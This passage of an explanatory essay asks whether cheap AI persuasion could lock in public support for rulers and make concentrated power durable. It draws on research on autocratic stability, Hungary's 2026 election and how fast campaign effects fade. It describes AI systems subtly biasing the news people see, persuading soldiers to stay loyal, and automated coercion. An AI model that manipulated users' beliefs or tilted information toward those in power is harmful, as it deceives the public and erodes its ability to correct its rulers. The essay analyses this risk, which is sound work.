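# Opinion lock-in: could AI persuasion make concentrated power last?

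## What would it mean for public opinion to be locked in?

Opinion lock-in is a possible state of a society in which most people support whoever holds power, and nothing that would normally change their minds can do so. Governments tend to lose support when an opposition party makes a better case, a newspaper uncovers a scandal, prices rise, or a war goes badly. Under opinion lock-in, all of these could still happen and most people would still support the government. The idea has drawn attention because AI systems can now hold persuasive conversations with very large numbers of people at little cost, and a ruler who could do enough of this might never lose majority support.

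The worry covers any *incumbent*, meaning whoever already holds power, whether a dictator, a government, a ruling party, or a company with political influence. The feared result is *durable power concentration*, in which a small group holds decisive power for generations with no working way to remove it. Much of the discussion assumes *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and government about as much as the industrial revolution did, partly by doing most of the work that now needs people. A society with locked-in opinion would have lost its capacity for *course correction*, the ability to notice and reverse a mistake in who rules or how.

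### A test for lock-in

Public opinion is locked in only if no organised rival, free press or visible policy failure could turn a majority against the incumbent. Approval ratings can't establish this, because a government with 80% support may still be defeated after one bad winter.

A rival can fail because people hear the case and stay unmoved, or because the case never reaches them, for instance when the incumbent controls the software that delivers their news. Both count as lock-in if the support is sincere and rivals have no way round the obstacle. Lock-in doesn't require lying. A persuader can do a great deal by selecting which facts to present, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that there may be no bright line between rational persuasion and manipulation. The test is therefore only whether the incumbent can still lose the support, regardless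 of how it was gained.

The test is hard to apply in advance, as Hungary's election of April 2026 showed. Viktor Orbán had governed for 16 years, and Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) described his political system as the most entrenched in the European Union and said it had looked durable. Péter Magyar, a former insider of Orbán's party Fidesz, had broken with him only two years earlier, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026), and had built a rival party called Tisza. With 98.9% of the votes counted, OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) put Tisza at 53% and Fidesz with its ally at 38%. Tisza's 138 of the 199 seats overstate the swing because the electoral system rewards the winning party, so the vote share is the relevant figure for the test. An organised rival could still win over a majority, so opinion in Hungary was not locked in.

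We can infer little from one election about a future incumbent with much stronger tools, but it does suggest that long tenure is weak evidence of lock-in. Although a rival's victory proves that opinion was movable, a defeat is very weak evidence that it wasn't, because the rival may have been inept or the voters may have been content.

### What it resembles

Support for a popular government is easy to mistake for lock-in. People may support their rulers because the rulers govern well, and they would stop if the rulers began to govern badly. Locked-in support would continue even then, but nobody can tell the difference while the rulers are governing well.

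A silenced public differs from one whose opinion is locked in. Most people may want the ruler gone but hide it because they fear the police. Social scientists call this concealment preference falsification. Such a ruler relies on *coercive force*, the capacity to compel through police, armies, prisons and surveillance. If the fear went away, people would show their hostility, whereas under opinion lock-in they would still vote for the incumbent. An *informational autocracy* falls between the two. It survives mainly by using propaganda and censorship, with little open violence, to convince people it is competent. It is probably the closest thing to opinion lock-in that exists now, but its support depends on that belief, which a large enough failure could still break.

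People in a polarised country often seem impossible to persuade, and individually they may be, but the majority can still be easy to overturn. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift opinion. It defines polarisation as ½ − |*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of the public that supports a policy, so polarisation is zero when everybody agrees and highest when the public splits evenly. An even split is also when it costs the elite least to change which side has the majority.

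How firmly public opinion is locked in depends on *persuasion cost*, which is what an actor must spend to move a given share of the public from one view to another. Kunievsky assumes that this cost rises faster than the share moved, since a few waverers are easier to win than a whole society. A rival who faces a 52% majority has to move 2% of the public to reach an even split. Against an 80% majority, the rival has to move 30%, which under this assumption costs more than fifteen times as much. Opinion lock-in therefore looks more like consensus than division, although even a large majority is not locked in if a rival can afford to break it up.

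Finally, a ruler could train AI systems to pursue certain goals and then have them run the state. The report *AGI and Lock-in* examines the possibility that such goals would persist for a very long time. Opinion lock-in is different because it is about what people themselves believe and want, and the public could detest the AI systems' goals.

### Support that lasts and support that needs renewing

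*Self-sustaining support* lasts after the persuasion that produced it has stopped. For example, a man whose grandmother took him to a football club's matches may still support that club at sixty, though nobody has tried to persuade him since. *Maintained support* lasts only while somebody keeps renewing the persuasion, as when a shopper buys one brand of soft drink while its advertisements are everywhere but drifts to other brands within months of the last advertisement.

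The difference matters to a rival because maintained support gives them an opening whenever the persuasion falters, while self-sustaining support can survive a budget cut, a broken server or the leader's death. But if renewing support costs almost nothing, an incumbent could keep doing it for decades, and people living under that incumbent might never notice the difference.

Researchers can investigate whether support is self-sustaining by measuring *retention*, the share of a persuasion effect still measurable later. If a conversation moves people by 10 points and they are still 4 points from where they started six months later, retention is 40%. Low retention is evidence against self-sustaining support, but an incumbent who can repeat the conversation every month may not need support to sustain itself.

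### Where the worry came from

The worry took shape on internet forums about the long-term risks of AI. In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked what would happen as technologies that already existed in weak form improved, such as recommendation feeds, chatbots and software for testing political messages. Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and expected progress to be gradual, with defences improving too, so that society's collective reasoning would get somewhat worse, but not massively. Kokotajlo also expected access to the tools to be uneven, which would probably lead to fewer and more powerful ideologies.

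Beth Barnes followed in 2021 with a longer essay. Barnes reasoned that friends and partners probably sway people far more than advertisements do, and that AI companions and assistants might be the first able to give that kind of personal attention to large numbers of people. Barnes thought the worst outcomes included stable authoritarianism, but guessed that the whole problem was perhaps ten times smaller than the danger of AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

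Later writers treated persuasion as part of a broader concern about who will control advanced AI. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Hadshar gives three ways this could happen: seizures of power with the help of AI, enormous wealth, and "epistemic interference", which means the erosion of most people's ability to understand events and act together in their own interest. Epistemic interference includes both persuasion campaigns and biased AI advisers. Hadshar doubts that it would be enough by itself. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post announcing the profile, Hadshar reports finding surprisingly little analysis of how it would work in practice.

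Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is much less guarded in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He lists propaganda alongside autonomous weapons and surveillance as a tool of future autocrats. He writes that AI systems that knew people intimately and influenced them over months or years could probably persuade many of them, perhaps most, to adopt any ideology.

### The argument in five premises

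Put together, these writings suggest an argument with five premises:

1. AI makes persuasion cheap and effective.
2. Incumbents get more of this persuasion than their rivals do.
3. Its effects last, or the incumbent can keep renewing them.
4. Competing sources of information and bad events cannot undo the effects.
5. Support of this kind keeps rulers in place where force alone would not.

The argument needs all five premises, and any one of them can fail while the other four hold. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17%. But the premises are not independent, because a state or company with far better AI than everyone else would make several of them more likely at once.

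The evidence is strongest on effectiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had picked the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than these debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length and compared it with elite debaters who had received extra coaching, so the advantage seems to come from the volume of information the AI provides. The accuracy of the claims made little difference to how persuasive they were.

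However, the participants were volunteers in paid surveys. People at home may not sit through 14 minutes of political argument with a machine, and even cheap persuasion won't be effective if nobody listens to it.

It is less clear who would gain the most persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues think influence could flow to the actors who can best afford the strongest systems, or to the companies that build them, since a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for. But they also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists against richer opponents. Hadshar, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, expects a large gap to remain even if everyone has good tools, because governments and big companies have more data and computing power and keep their best models to themselves. This is a reason to expect inequality, but not to expect that today's incumbents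 will benefit, because an AI company could just as well use its advantage to unseat a government.

In the same experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. This is somewhat reassuring, since a single conversation produces little self-sustaining support. AI persuasion could still make an incumbent's power last if the incumbent can renew the effect, which would require people to keep talking to its AI. Amodei imagines a personal agent that shapes its user's opinions over years, and a short chat with an unfamiliar AI is poor evidence about whether that would work.

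The claim that nothing could undo the effects is the most demanding of the five. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, raised a study co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, according to which most people still get their news from mainstream outlets they trust and are harder to convince of falsehoods than alarmed commentators suppose. Hadshar does not expect those habits to last, because as events speed up and the amount of material grows, people will need AI systems to tell them what deserves their attention, and whoever trains those systems can tilt the selection. Qureshi objected that people would discount what an AI told them about its own maker. Hadshar agreed in part, since bad enough advice might drive people away from AI altogether, but worried more about a bias too slight to provoke that reaction. It is harder to hide bad events that people experience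 directly, such as losing a job, though people may still rely on the news to work out who is to blame.

Unshakeable public support matters only if rulers depend on it. Amodei thinks propaganda could keep a population loyal under a level of repression that would otherwise start a rebellion, in which case public support would prevent a revolt that force could not. But a few generals can still overthrow a popular ruler. Rulers might also stop depending on public support because force alone becomes enough. Hadshar points out in a profile for 80,000 Hours that strikes and uprisings become less effective once machines do the work and the fighting. A ruler would then have *automated coercion*, meaning coercive force exercised by AI systems and robots, without soldiers or officials who could refuse an order, and might not need to persuade anyone.

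## Do authoritarian regimes last because people believe in them or because they control force?

Every dictatorship so far has needed people to carry out its orders, so every dictator has had to care what at least some people think. Political scientists disagree about whether those people include the general public. Some find that the longest-lived regimes depend on loyal party officials and soldiers, and can survive famines and military disasters. Others find that many recent rulers have used little violence and stayed in office because most citizens thought they were doing a good job. If public belief was never what kept rulers in power, a ruler who used AI to win everybody over would gain less security than people who fear opinion lock-in assume.

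### Three supports of autocracy

Gerschewski (2013) argued in *The three pillars of stability* that autocracies depend on legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation, the process of gaining support, keeps ordinary citizens from rising up. Repression, the use or threat of physical punishment, deters organised opponents. Co-optation ties generals, business owners and other powerful people to the ruler, often through jobs, contracts or bribes, so that the elite doesn't split.

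Legitimation in this sense includes active consent, passive obedience and mere toleration, so it can succeed even if people don't believe in the regime. Gerschewski also separates support that people give in return for something, such as rising wages or safe streets, from support for what the regime stands for, such as an ideology, a religion or a charismatic leader. Many Mexicans voted for the ruling party for decades because they remembered years of economic growth, and it lost the presidency in 2000 when younger voters without those memories turned against it. East Germany's rulers came under pressure in the 1970s to deliver results instead of utopian promises, but failed. Gerschewski concludes that autocracies depend on performance more than people often assume, but concedes that the evidence is anecdotal.

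Each support can grow in two ways. Usually it is maintained support, which the ruler has to keep working to sustain. Gerschewski compares such a ruler to a plate spinner whose plates fall once he stops. More rarely, a support reinforces itself. After North Korea's leaders introduced their official doctrine, Juche, in 1955, each new believer may have made the next one easier to win over. Kunievsky assumes the opposite, that the cost of persuasion rises faster than the share of the public moved. If each convert does make the next easier to win over, an incumbent with a large majority would find the last doubters easy to convert. But North Korea also built a dense network of prison camps at the end of the 1950s, so nobody can tell how much the doctrine spread through belief and how much through fear.

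The supports also strengthen one another. When a ruler buys off ambitious insiders, the opposition loses possible leaders, and repression makes protest riskier for everybody else. A popular ruler can win over the elite with smaller rewards. The link between legitimation and repression is less reliable. A popular regime has fewer people to repress, but repression can destroy its popularity, and studies have variously found that repression increases dissent, reduces it or makes no difference. A regime with a strong ideology can present its violence as necessary more easily than one that claims only to manage the country well. Gerschewski therefore expects stable autocracies to take two main forms. One combines ideology, harsh repression and a ruling party, and the other combines economic performance, milder repression and patronage.

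Statistical tests provide limited evidence for the scheme. In 2014 the political scientists Hans Lueders and Aurel Croissant applied it to elections in autocracies between 1990 and 2009. They found that it explained little about which governments survived in competitive autocracies, where opposition parties have a real but unfair chance of winning. The scheme does better on the same data when its supports are considered in combination. No single support seems to matter alone, but two combinations are associated with survival, and they differ mainly in how the rulers justify their power. No combination explains well why rulers lose. These results are weak evidence either way, because rulers in the data seldom lost and the measures of legitimation are crude. Still, the scheme does worst in competitive autocracies, where public opinion ought to matter most.

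Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, argue that legitimation is the most important factor in keeping autocracies in power, but mainly because of its effect on the elite. They compared six types of autocracy between 1946 and 2009. The chances of breakdown below are their estimates for a typical country in the 1990s that doesn't depend on natural resources.

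| Type of regime | Average duration in years | Chance of breakdown per year | Chance per year, allowing for repression and co-optation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling monarchy | 21.6 | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Communist | 20.3 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Personal dictatorship | 12.5 | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Autocracy with multi-party elections | 11.1 | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Other one-party state | 8.4 | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Military | 8.4 | 26.7% | 4.1% |

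The figures in the last column come from a smaller dataset that starts in the 1970s. Monarchies and communist regimes are the most durable in both sets of estimates, but the order of the others changes too much to rely on.

Kailitz and Stockemer argue that these two types of regime last because of what their elites would lose if they fell. An aristocrat has no privileges without the monarchy, and a communist official's career, home and social standing all depend on the party. Such people will defend the regime even if they have privately stopped believing in it. The study supports this claim about elite self-interest, but it did not test whether anybody believed in the regime, since it used regime type as a stand-in for how rulers justified themselves.

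Its findings on repression and co-optation are harder to interpret. Regimes that repressed more were more likely to break down, but rulers who are already in trouble probably repress more. Kailitz and Stockemer write that co-optation also shortens a regime's life, although their own estimates point the other way. They add that mass uprisings, rather than splits in the elite, eventually brought down most communist regimes and ruling monarchies. Apparently, a united elite can hold off the public for a long time, but public opinion still matters.

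### Regimes born in revolution

Some regimes have lasted even though their subjects had strong reasons to abandon them. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) examines 355 autocracies since 1900 and finds 20 that came out of a social revolution, including the Soviet Union, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. In a social revolution, as they define it, a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the old regime by force, the old state collapses, and the new rulers set about transforming society.

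About 71% of revolutionary regimes survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. In any given year they were about a fifth as likely to break down. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives their average life as nearly 40 years, against 15 for the rest. The difference remains when Levitsky and Way control for national wealth, economic growth, oil and type of regime. The 71% figure seems to leave out the revolutionary governments of Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, which lasted only months. Including them, using the dates in the chapter's list, lowers it to roughly 64%. That is still far above the 19% for other autocracies, which would presumably fall too if it included governments that lasted only months.

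Good government can't explain why these regimes lasted, since a public that judged its rulers on results would have thrown them out. China's Communist Party kept power through the Great Leap Forward, a catastrophic attempt at rapid industrialisation, and Cuba's rulers survived an economic collapse after they lost Soviet support. In 1941 Stalin ignored warnings of a German invasion and lost vast territories within weeks. He later admitted that any other government would have fallen after such losses.

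Levitsky and Way argue that these regimes last because of the wars that revolutions provoke. New revolutionary governments are usually weak, but they seize property, attack religious institutions or try to spread the revolution abroad, and their enemies fight back. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. Some governments lost and collapsed, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia. Those that survived usually came out of the fighting with a united elite, strong and loyal security forces, and few organised rivals.

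*A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* describes how each of these protects the regime. Leaders who feel under siege treat defection as treason. Leon Trotsky despised Stalin and had the prestige to oppose him, yet pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group after it shut him out. Revolutionaries also build new armies from their own fighters, so party leaders and generals are often the same people. The military overthrew only two of the 20 regimes, and Stalin faced no challenge from the army even though he purged 90% of its top officers in 1937 and 1938. War also gives rulers an excuse to destroy other parties, landowners and religious organisations. People may still be angry afterwards, but they have no organisation through which to act. The Soviet secret police also had about 11 million informers, who could report anyone trying to build one.

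Loyal forces matter most during mass protests. Governments fell in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Tunisia in 2011 because they were unwilling or unable to keep repressing protests. China's army obeyed orders to crush the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard obeyed orders to crush protests in 2009 and 2019. Large numbers of citizens had turned against the government in all of these cases, but the cases differed in whether security forces would act against them.

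Belief still plays a part, because the officers who obeyed orders to fire on crowds often saw themselves as defenders of the revolution. But only the belief of a small part of the population matters, and it fades. Levitsky and Way find that elite cohesion weakens fastest, as threats recede and the founders die. Willingness to fire on crowds also seems to decline as the founding generation dies, and Soviet leaders had trouble getting their forces to put down protests in the late 1980s. Surveillance systems and the absence of organised rivals last much longer.

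Twenty cases are not many. Countries also don't have revolutions at random, so something else may produce both revolutions and durable regimes. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions happen where states are collapsing, which ought to make the next regime weaker. This answers the most obvious version of the objection well, but it can't rule out every hidden cause.

A review of the book that contains the chapter, also called *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), raises a different problem. Only six of the 20 regimes ever had a cohesive elite, a loyal coercive apparatus and no organised rivals, and at least five of the six were communist. Algeria's regime lasted six decades with just one of these advantages. The book leaves out 13 regimes because they were under foreign control. According to the reviewer, most of the Eastern European communist governments in that group had all three advantages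 without a revolution of their own. If so, communist rule may explain some of the durability that Levitsky and Way attribute to revolution. Those governments were also durable, but nearly all of them fell within a few months in 1989.

### Rule by reputation

Most autocrats today never led a revolution, and many of them kill very few people. Guriev and Treisman (2015), in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, offer a mathematical model of how such rulers stay in power. It is the formal basis of the idea of informational autocracy, and it works as follows:

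1. A ruler is either competent or incompetent. Living standards are higher on average under a competent ruler, but luck affects them too.
2. A small informed elite can tell which kind of ruler the country has. The public can't observe this directly.
3. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying the elite's silence, or police to put down revolts. All of this spending comes at the expense of the public's living standards.
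4. Members of the elite can tell the public what they know through independent media, unless the ruler has censored them or bought them off.
5. Citizens consider their living standards, the propaganda and any messages from the elite, and judge whether the ruler is competent.
6. If they conclude that the ruler is incompetent, they rise up.

In Guriev and Treisman's model, citizens reason sensibly from poor information. An incompetent ruler in the model can still stay in power as long as economic shocks are not too large, and the ruler's reputation may improve even while living standards fall.

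An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose citizens initially think there is a 50% chance that their ruler is competent. A mildly bad year occurs 30% of the time under a competent ruler and 40% of the time under an incompetent one. The elite always tries to expose an incompetent ruler, but censorship stops it half the time, and the citizens know this. If a mildly bad year passes and nobody exposes the ruler, the citizens should raise their estimate to 60%, because the silence is stronger evidence of competence than the bad year is of incompetence. Now suppose the country has a deep slump instead, which censorship can't hide and which occurs 2% of the time under a competent ruler and 20% of the time under an incompetent one. If again nobody exposes the ruler, their estimate should fall to about 17%.

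Cheap AI persuasion would help such a ruler by leaving more money for living standards, and it could also make the propaganda more convincing. But to produce opinion lock-in, it would also have to keep the ruler in power through the deep slump, by persuading people who had lost their jobs that somebody else was responsible. This is plausible. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) reports that Kremlin spokesmen have had some success in blaming foreign enemies for bad economic news.

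Informational autocracy doesn't suit every country. Where few people are educated, repression often takes fewer resources. In very modern countries the informed elite is usually too large to silence, and Guriev and Treisman expect democracy. Informational autocracy is possible in countries between these extremes, if the state can control most of what ordinary citizens hear about politics. Economic growth can therefore also undermine a ruler, by producing more educated people. Taiwan went from open dictatorship to informational autocracy and then, in the 1990s, to democracy.

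Guriev and Treisman examined whether rulers have become less violent, using records on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Among those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. Human rights groups have become better at finding abuses, so the true decline may be larger. A drop in civil wars doesn't explain the decline in killings, which is steeper when countries with civil wars are left out.

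The fall in violence in these figures could mean that rulers have become more popular, or that they have become better at using force. If a state can identify organisers early, it doesn't need to shoot crowds later. Guriev and Treisman themselves describe rulers who detain activists for a few days, charge them with unrelated crimes or get them fired, and they note that new surveillance technology has made it easier to stop people before they act.

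Guriev and Treisman's survey evidence bears more directly on belief. The Gallup World Poll surveyed about 1,000 people in each of more than 120 countries, asking whether their media were free and whether they approved of their leaders. Guriev and Treisman used a university education as a rough sign of belonging to the informed elite. Where the press was free, graduates and other people gave the same answers about media freedom. Where it wasn't, graduates were up to almost eight percentage points more likely to say so. In authoritarian states, graduates also approved of their leaders less than other people did, even though they were more satisfied with their lives.

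This is what we would expect if propaganda were fooling the less informed. But eight points is a modest gap, and graduates may object to authoritarian rule for reasons unrelated to better information. People in a dictatorship may also not answer honestly when asked about the dictator. Guriev and Treisman reply that most experts believe Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Hugo Chávez were all genuinely popular for substantial periods.

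### Why measured support can vanish

The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution around preference falsification, which is when people misrepresent their real views because of social pressure. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he argued that the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody because preference falsification had been so widespread. Preference falsification makes public opinion unstable in a way that no survey of stated opinions can detect.

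Suppose ten people on a street all privately dislike the government. Each will protest once enough of the others do, but the number they need varies. One person needs nobody else, two people need two others, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine. Only the first person protests, so the street looks loyal, and the other nine would tell a pollster that they support the government. Then the police arrest the son of one of the people who needed two others, and this parent becomes willing to join a single protester. There are now two protesters, which is enough for the next person to join, and so on until all ten are protesting, even though only one person's feelings changed, and only a little.

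Something like this happened in East Germany. In May 1989 the authorities announced that nearly 99% of voters had backed the official list in local elections. Fraud accounted for some of that figure, but most people turned out and voted as the state expected. By October tens of thousands were marching in Leipzig, and in November the Berlin Wall opened. In the free election of March 1990, the ruling party's successor won about 16% of the vote. East Germans had hardly changed their minds so completely in ten months, and many had stopped pretending to support the party.

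People stopped pretending partly because the threat of force had weakened. Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the governments of Eastern Europe, and the security forces in Leipzig did not fire on the crowd. Much of the obedience that the rulers attributed to loyalty had come from fear, and little protected them once people were no longer afraid. The Chinese Communist Party also faced huge protests in 1989, but it used the army and is still in power. So 1989 is better evidence for the importance of force than for the importance of belief.

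Kuran's theory also shows how a ruler could benefit from changing people's private opinions. The chain reaction requires many people who secretly oppose the government. If six of the ten people on the street truly liked the government, the protest would stop at four. A ruler who used AI to turn pretended support into real support would remove the weakness that destroyed the regimes of 1989, and would be safer if the police hesitated. But outside observers couldn't tell real support from pretended support, and the ruler might not be able to either.

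### Hungary, April 2026

Guriev and Treisman called Viktor Orbán's Hungary an informational autocracy in 2019, so his defeat on 12 April 2026 is a rare test of their theory. Orbán had not silenced his critics by force. Guriev and Treisman describe how his government withheld state advertising from critical radio stations until they were vulnerable to takeover by its allies. In 2018, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation. Critical websites and broadcasters still existed, but many Hungarians, particularly outside the big cities, heard mostly the government's version of events.

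The electoral rules favoured Fidesz too. After Orbán returned to power in 2010, his majority cut the number of seats, redrew the districts and gave the largest party extra help. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with about 45% of the vote. But these rules magnify the lead of whichever party is ahead, and in 2026 that was Tisza. Fidesz's share of the vote fell by about 16 points, from about 54% in 2022. At least one Hungarian voter in seven must have moved away from Fidesz in those four years, or been replaced by somebody who voted differently, despite the advantages it had built up.

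Four explanations have been prominent, and all fit the model fairly well. The economy had barely grown since 2022, and inflation had passed 25% early in 2023, a shock people could see in supermarket prices. Corruption made the hardship harder to excuse, because voters could see that people close to the government were getting rich. Péter Magyar's accusations carried weight because he came from Fidesz. In the model's terms, he was a member of the informed elite whom the ruler had failed to keep silent. He also spent much of two years touring small towns and villages, where Fidesz had been strongest, so he could reach voters without going through the government's media.

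A single election can't show which of these mattered most. A slump without a credible rival might have produced only apathy, and Magyar might have won little support during a boom. The combination matters for opinion lock-in because it suggests that a ruler has to guard against several dangers at once. Orbán had kept control of most of the media, but he couldn't prevent an economic downturn from coinciding with Magyar's defection and his speeches in village squares.

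Some of the voters who left Fidesz may have believed its propaganda until their own experience contradicted it. Others may have discounted most of it but voted for the party for years because they liked its family benefits or distrusted the old opposition. Vote totals can't distinguish between these groups. Polls do show that fear was not hiding public opinion as it had in East Germany. Independent pollsters had Tisza ahead from late 2024, although firms close to the government kept reporting a Fidesz lead through 2025. Many Hungarians were evidently willing to tell a stranger that they intended to vote against Orbán. The large minority who stayed with him suggests that much of his support was sincere and durable.

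The Hungarian case doesn't show what force could have achieved, because Orbán conceded and did not order the police or the army to keep him in office. We don't know whether they would have obeyed. Hungary's security forces had never fought a war for Fidesz, and the country belonged to the European Union, which had already withheld money over Hungary's treatment of its courts. A ruler with fewer outside ties and a more loyal army might have lost the same election and stayed. Guriev and Treisman also acknowledge that the line between a poor democracy and an informational autocracy is blurred, so Orbán's defeat could also be seen as an ordinary election loss in a democracy.

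### Belief without force, and force without belief

A ruler whom people believe in but who doesn't control force can be overthrown by anyone who does. Thailand's prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra won a landslide in February 2005, and the army removed him in September 2006. A popular ruler who avoids a coup can still be voted out after a bad enough slump, unless persuasion becomes strong enough to keep voters loyal through it.

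Popularity can, however, give a ruler the time and consent needed to build up force. Erdoğan had years of real public support before the attempted coup of 2016. Afterwards his government detained tens of thousands of people, and Guriev and Treisman suggest that Turkey may have gone back to open dictatorship. An incumbent with AI persuasion might do the same, and would need public support only until the security forces were loyal and the rivals were gone. Persuasion could then lead to a lasting concentration of power even if its effects on opinion were short-lived.

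Force without public belief has kept some governments in power for decades, and using it doesn't always backfire. Guriev and Treisman cite research on 46 occasions between 1989 and 2011 when a government killed more than 25 people in response to an unarmed protest. The killings led to further protest in 30% of cases and to defections from the security forces in 17%. Both are serious risks for a ruler, but in most cases neither happened.

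Such a ruler needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials. They may cooperate because they believe in the regime, fear it or would be poorer without it. AI persuasion could be most valuable to an unpopular government when aimed at this group. It would have to keep perhaps a few hundred thousand people loyal, rather than a whole nation, and it could address them at work every day. It might also slow the decay that Levitsky and Way describe, if it could give younger officers something like the founders' commitment, as dictatorships have long tried to do through schooling. Automated coercion would reduce the number of people whose loyalty a ruler needed, and so the number worth persuading.

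## How quickly do the effects of political messages fade?

A ruler who relies on persuading a whole nation, or only its soldiers, has to repeat the messages as their effects wear off. Most research on how long the effects last comes from the United States, where political scientists have tested television advertisements, newspaper articles, phone calls and home visits. They usually find that at least half of the effect is gone within two weeks, although a few effects have lasted for months.

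### Measuring retention

To measure retention, researchers decide at random who receives a message, survey everybody soon afterwards, and ask the same questions again days or weeks later. They then divide the later difference between the two groups by the first difference. Suppose 56% of the people who saw a message support a policy, against 50% of those who didn't, and a month later the figures are 55% and 52%. The difference has shrunk from six points to three, so retention is 50%. Without the second group, almost all of the effect would seem to have lasted, because support among people who saw the message fell by only one point.

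*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) uses this ratio to compare 18 experiments. The ratio is unstable when the first effect is small. In one experiment, retention was 99% with a standard error of 114 percentage points, so the effect could have vanished or doubled. Many researchers check only whether the later effect is statistically significant, which can also mislead. Coppock cites an older experiment in which an effect fell from 0.71 to 0.41 points on a seven-point scale over ten days. The later effect wasn't significant, partly because half of the participants had dropped out, yet 58% of the original effect seems to have remained.

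Dropouts cause a further problem because the people who answer a second survey may have been easier or harder to persuade than those who didn't. Coppock therefore calculates both effects only for people who answered both surveys. This works if the message didn't influence who dropped out, but it doesn't measure the effects on the people who did.

People may also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. If they feel that pressure only in the first survey, the effect will seem to fade although nobody's opinion has changed. If they remember their first answers and repeat them, the effect will seem to last. In some of the experiments, Coppock changed the layout of the questions to make old answers harder to copy, which made little difference. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) hid the connection between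 the surveys and the canvassing. Their participants signed up for long surveys on many subjects, and a canvasser later knocked on their doors without mentioning the survey.

### Election campaigns

In January 2006, the campaign to re-elect Rick Perry as governor of Texas let researchers randomly choose when his television advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how often they would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, interviewed about 1,000 voters a day while the campaign spent roughly $2 million on television and radio. Perry's standing rose by an average of 4.73 points in the weeks when the television advertisements aired, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials. The television advertising cost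 less than $5 for each voter it moved. The effect disappeared within about a week, measuring −0.17 points in the following week, which is effectively zero.

Presidential advertising seems to have a slightly larger lasting effect. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with records of the advertisements shown in each person's area. They estimate that half of an advertisement's effect was gone after about four days, and that 5% to 10% remained after six weeks. The advertisements were not randomly assigned, and the estimated half-life ranges from two to 11 days depending on the curve used to describe forgetting. In the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was only one or two days, and they found no lasting effect.

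The small effects that remain can add up if the advertising continues. Hill and colleagues estimate that a presidential candidate who airs two advertisements for every one of the opponent's for six weeks gains 2.9 points. About half of the effect that remains on election day comes from the last week of advertising, and the other half from the previous five weeks. In lower-level races, they conclude that candidates can use advertising to gain votes temporarily but not to keep them. Meg Whitman outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million in the 2010 race for governor of California and led until mid-September, but lost badly once Brown began to spend.

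This maintained support can still decide an election. Using county results from 2000, Hill and colleagues found that advertisements shown the day before the vote had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those from the previous six weeks. An incumbent who needs a majority only on election day could save the persuasion for the last week, but one who fears a sudden uprising would have to keep it going all the time.

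Kalla and Broockman are more doubtful that late persuasion works. They combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, covering mail, phone calls, advertising and doorstep visits by real campaigns. Their best guess from the earlier studies is that contact within two months of a general election changes the choice of one voter in 800, which is indistinguishable from zero. The average effect in their own experiments was also about zero. They had much less evidence on television than on personal contact, so their results don't directly contradict Hill and colleagues.

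We can learn little about how quickly effects fade from most of the 49 experiments, because they found no effect in the first place. The useful experiments are those in which a campaign reached voters early. In one, mail sent months before a state legislative election raised support by three points, but the gain had disappeared when researchers surveyed the same people closer to the vote. In Ohio, canvassers raised support for a Senate candidate by about six points in late August 2016, but none of that gain remained on election day.

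Effects were larger in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to choose. After canvassers visited voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, support for the canvassers' candidate was 11 points higher a week later and nine points higher in the last week of the campaign. The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the effect had disappeared by then.

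### Information and framing

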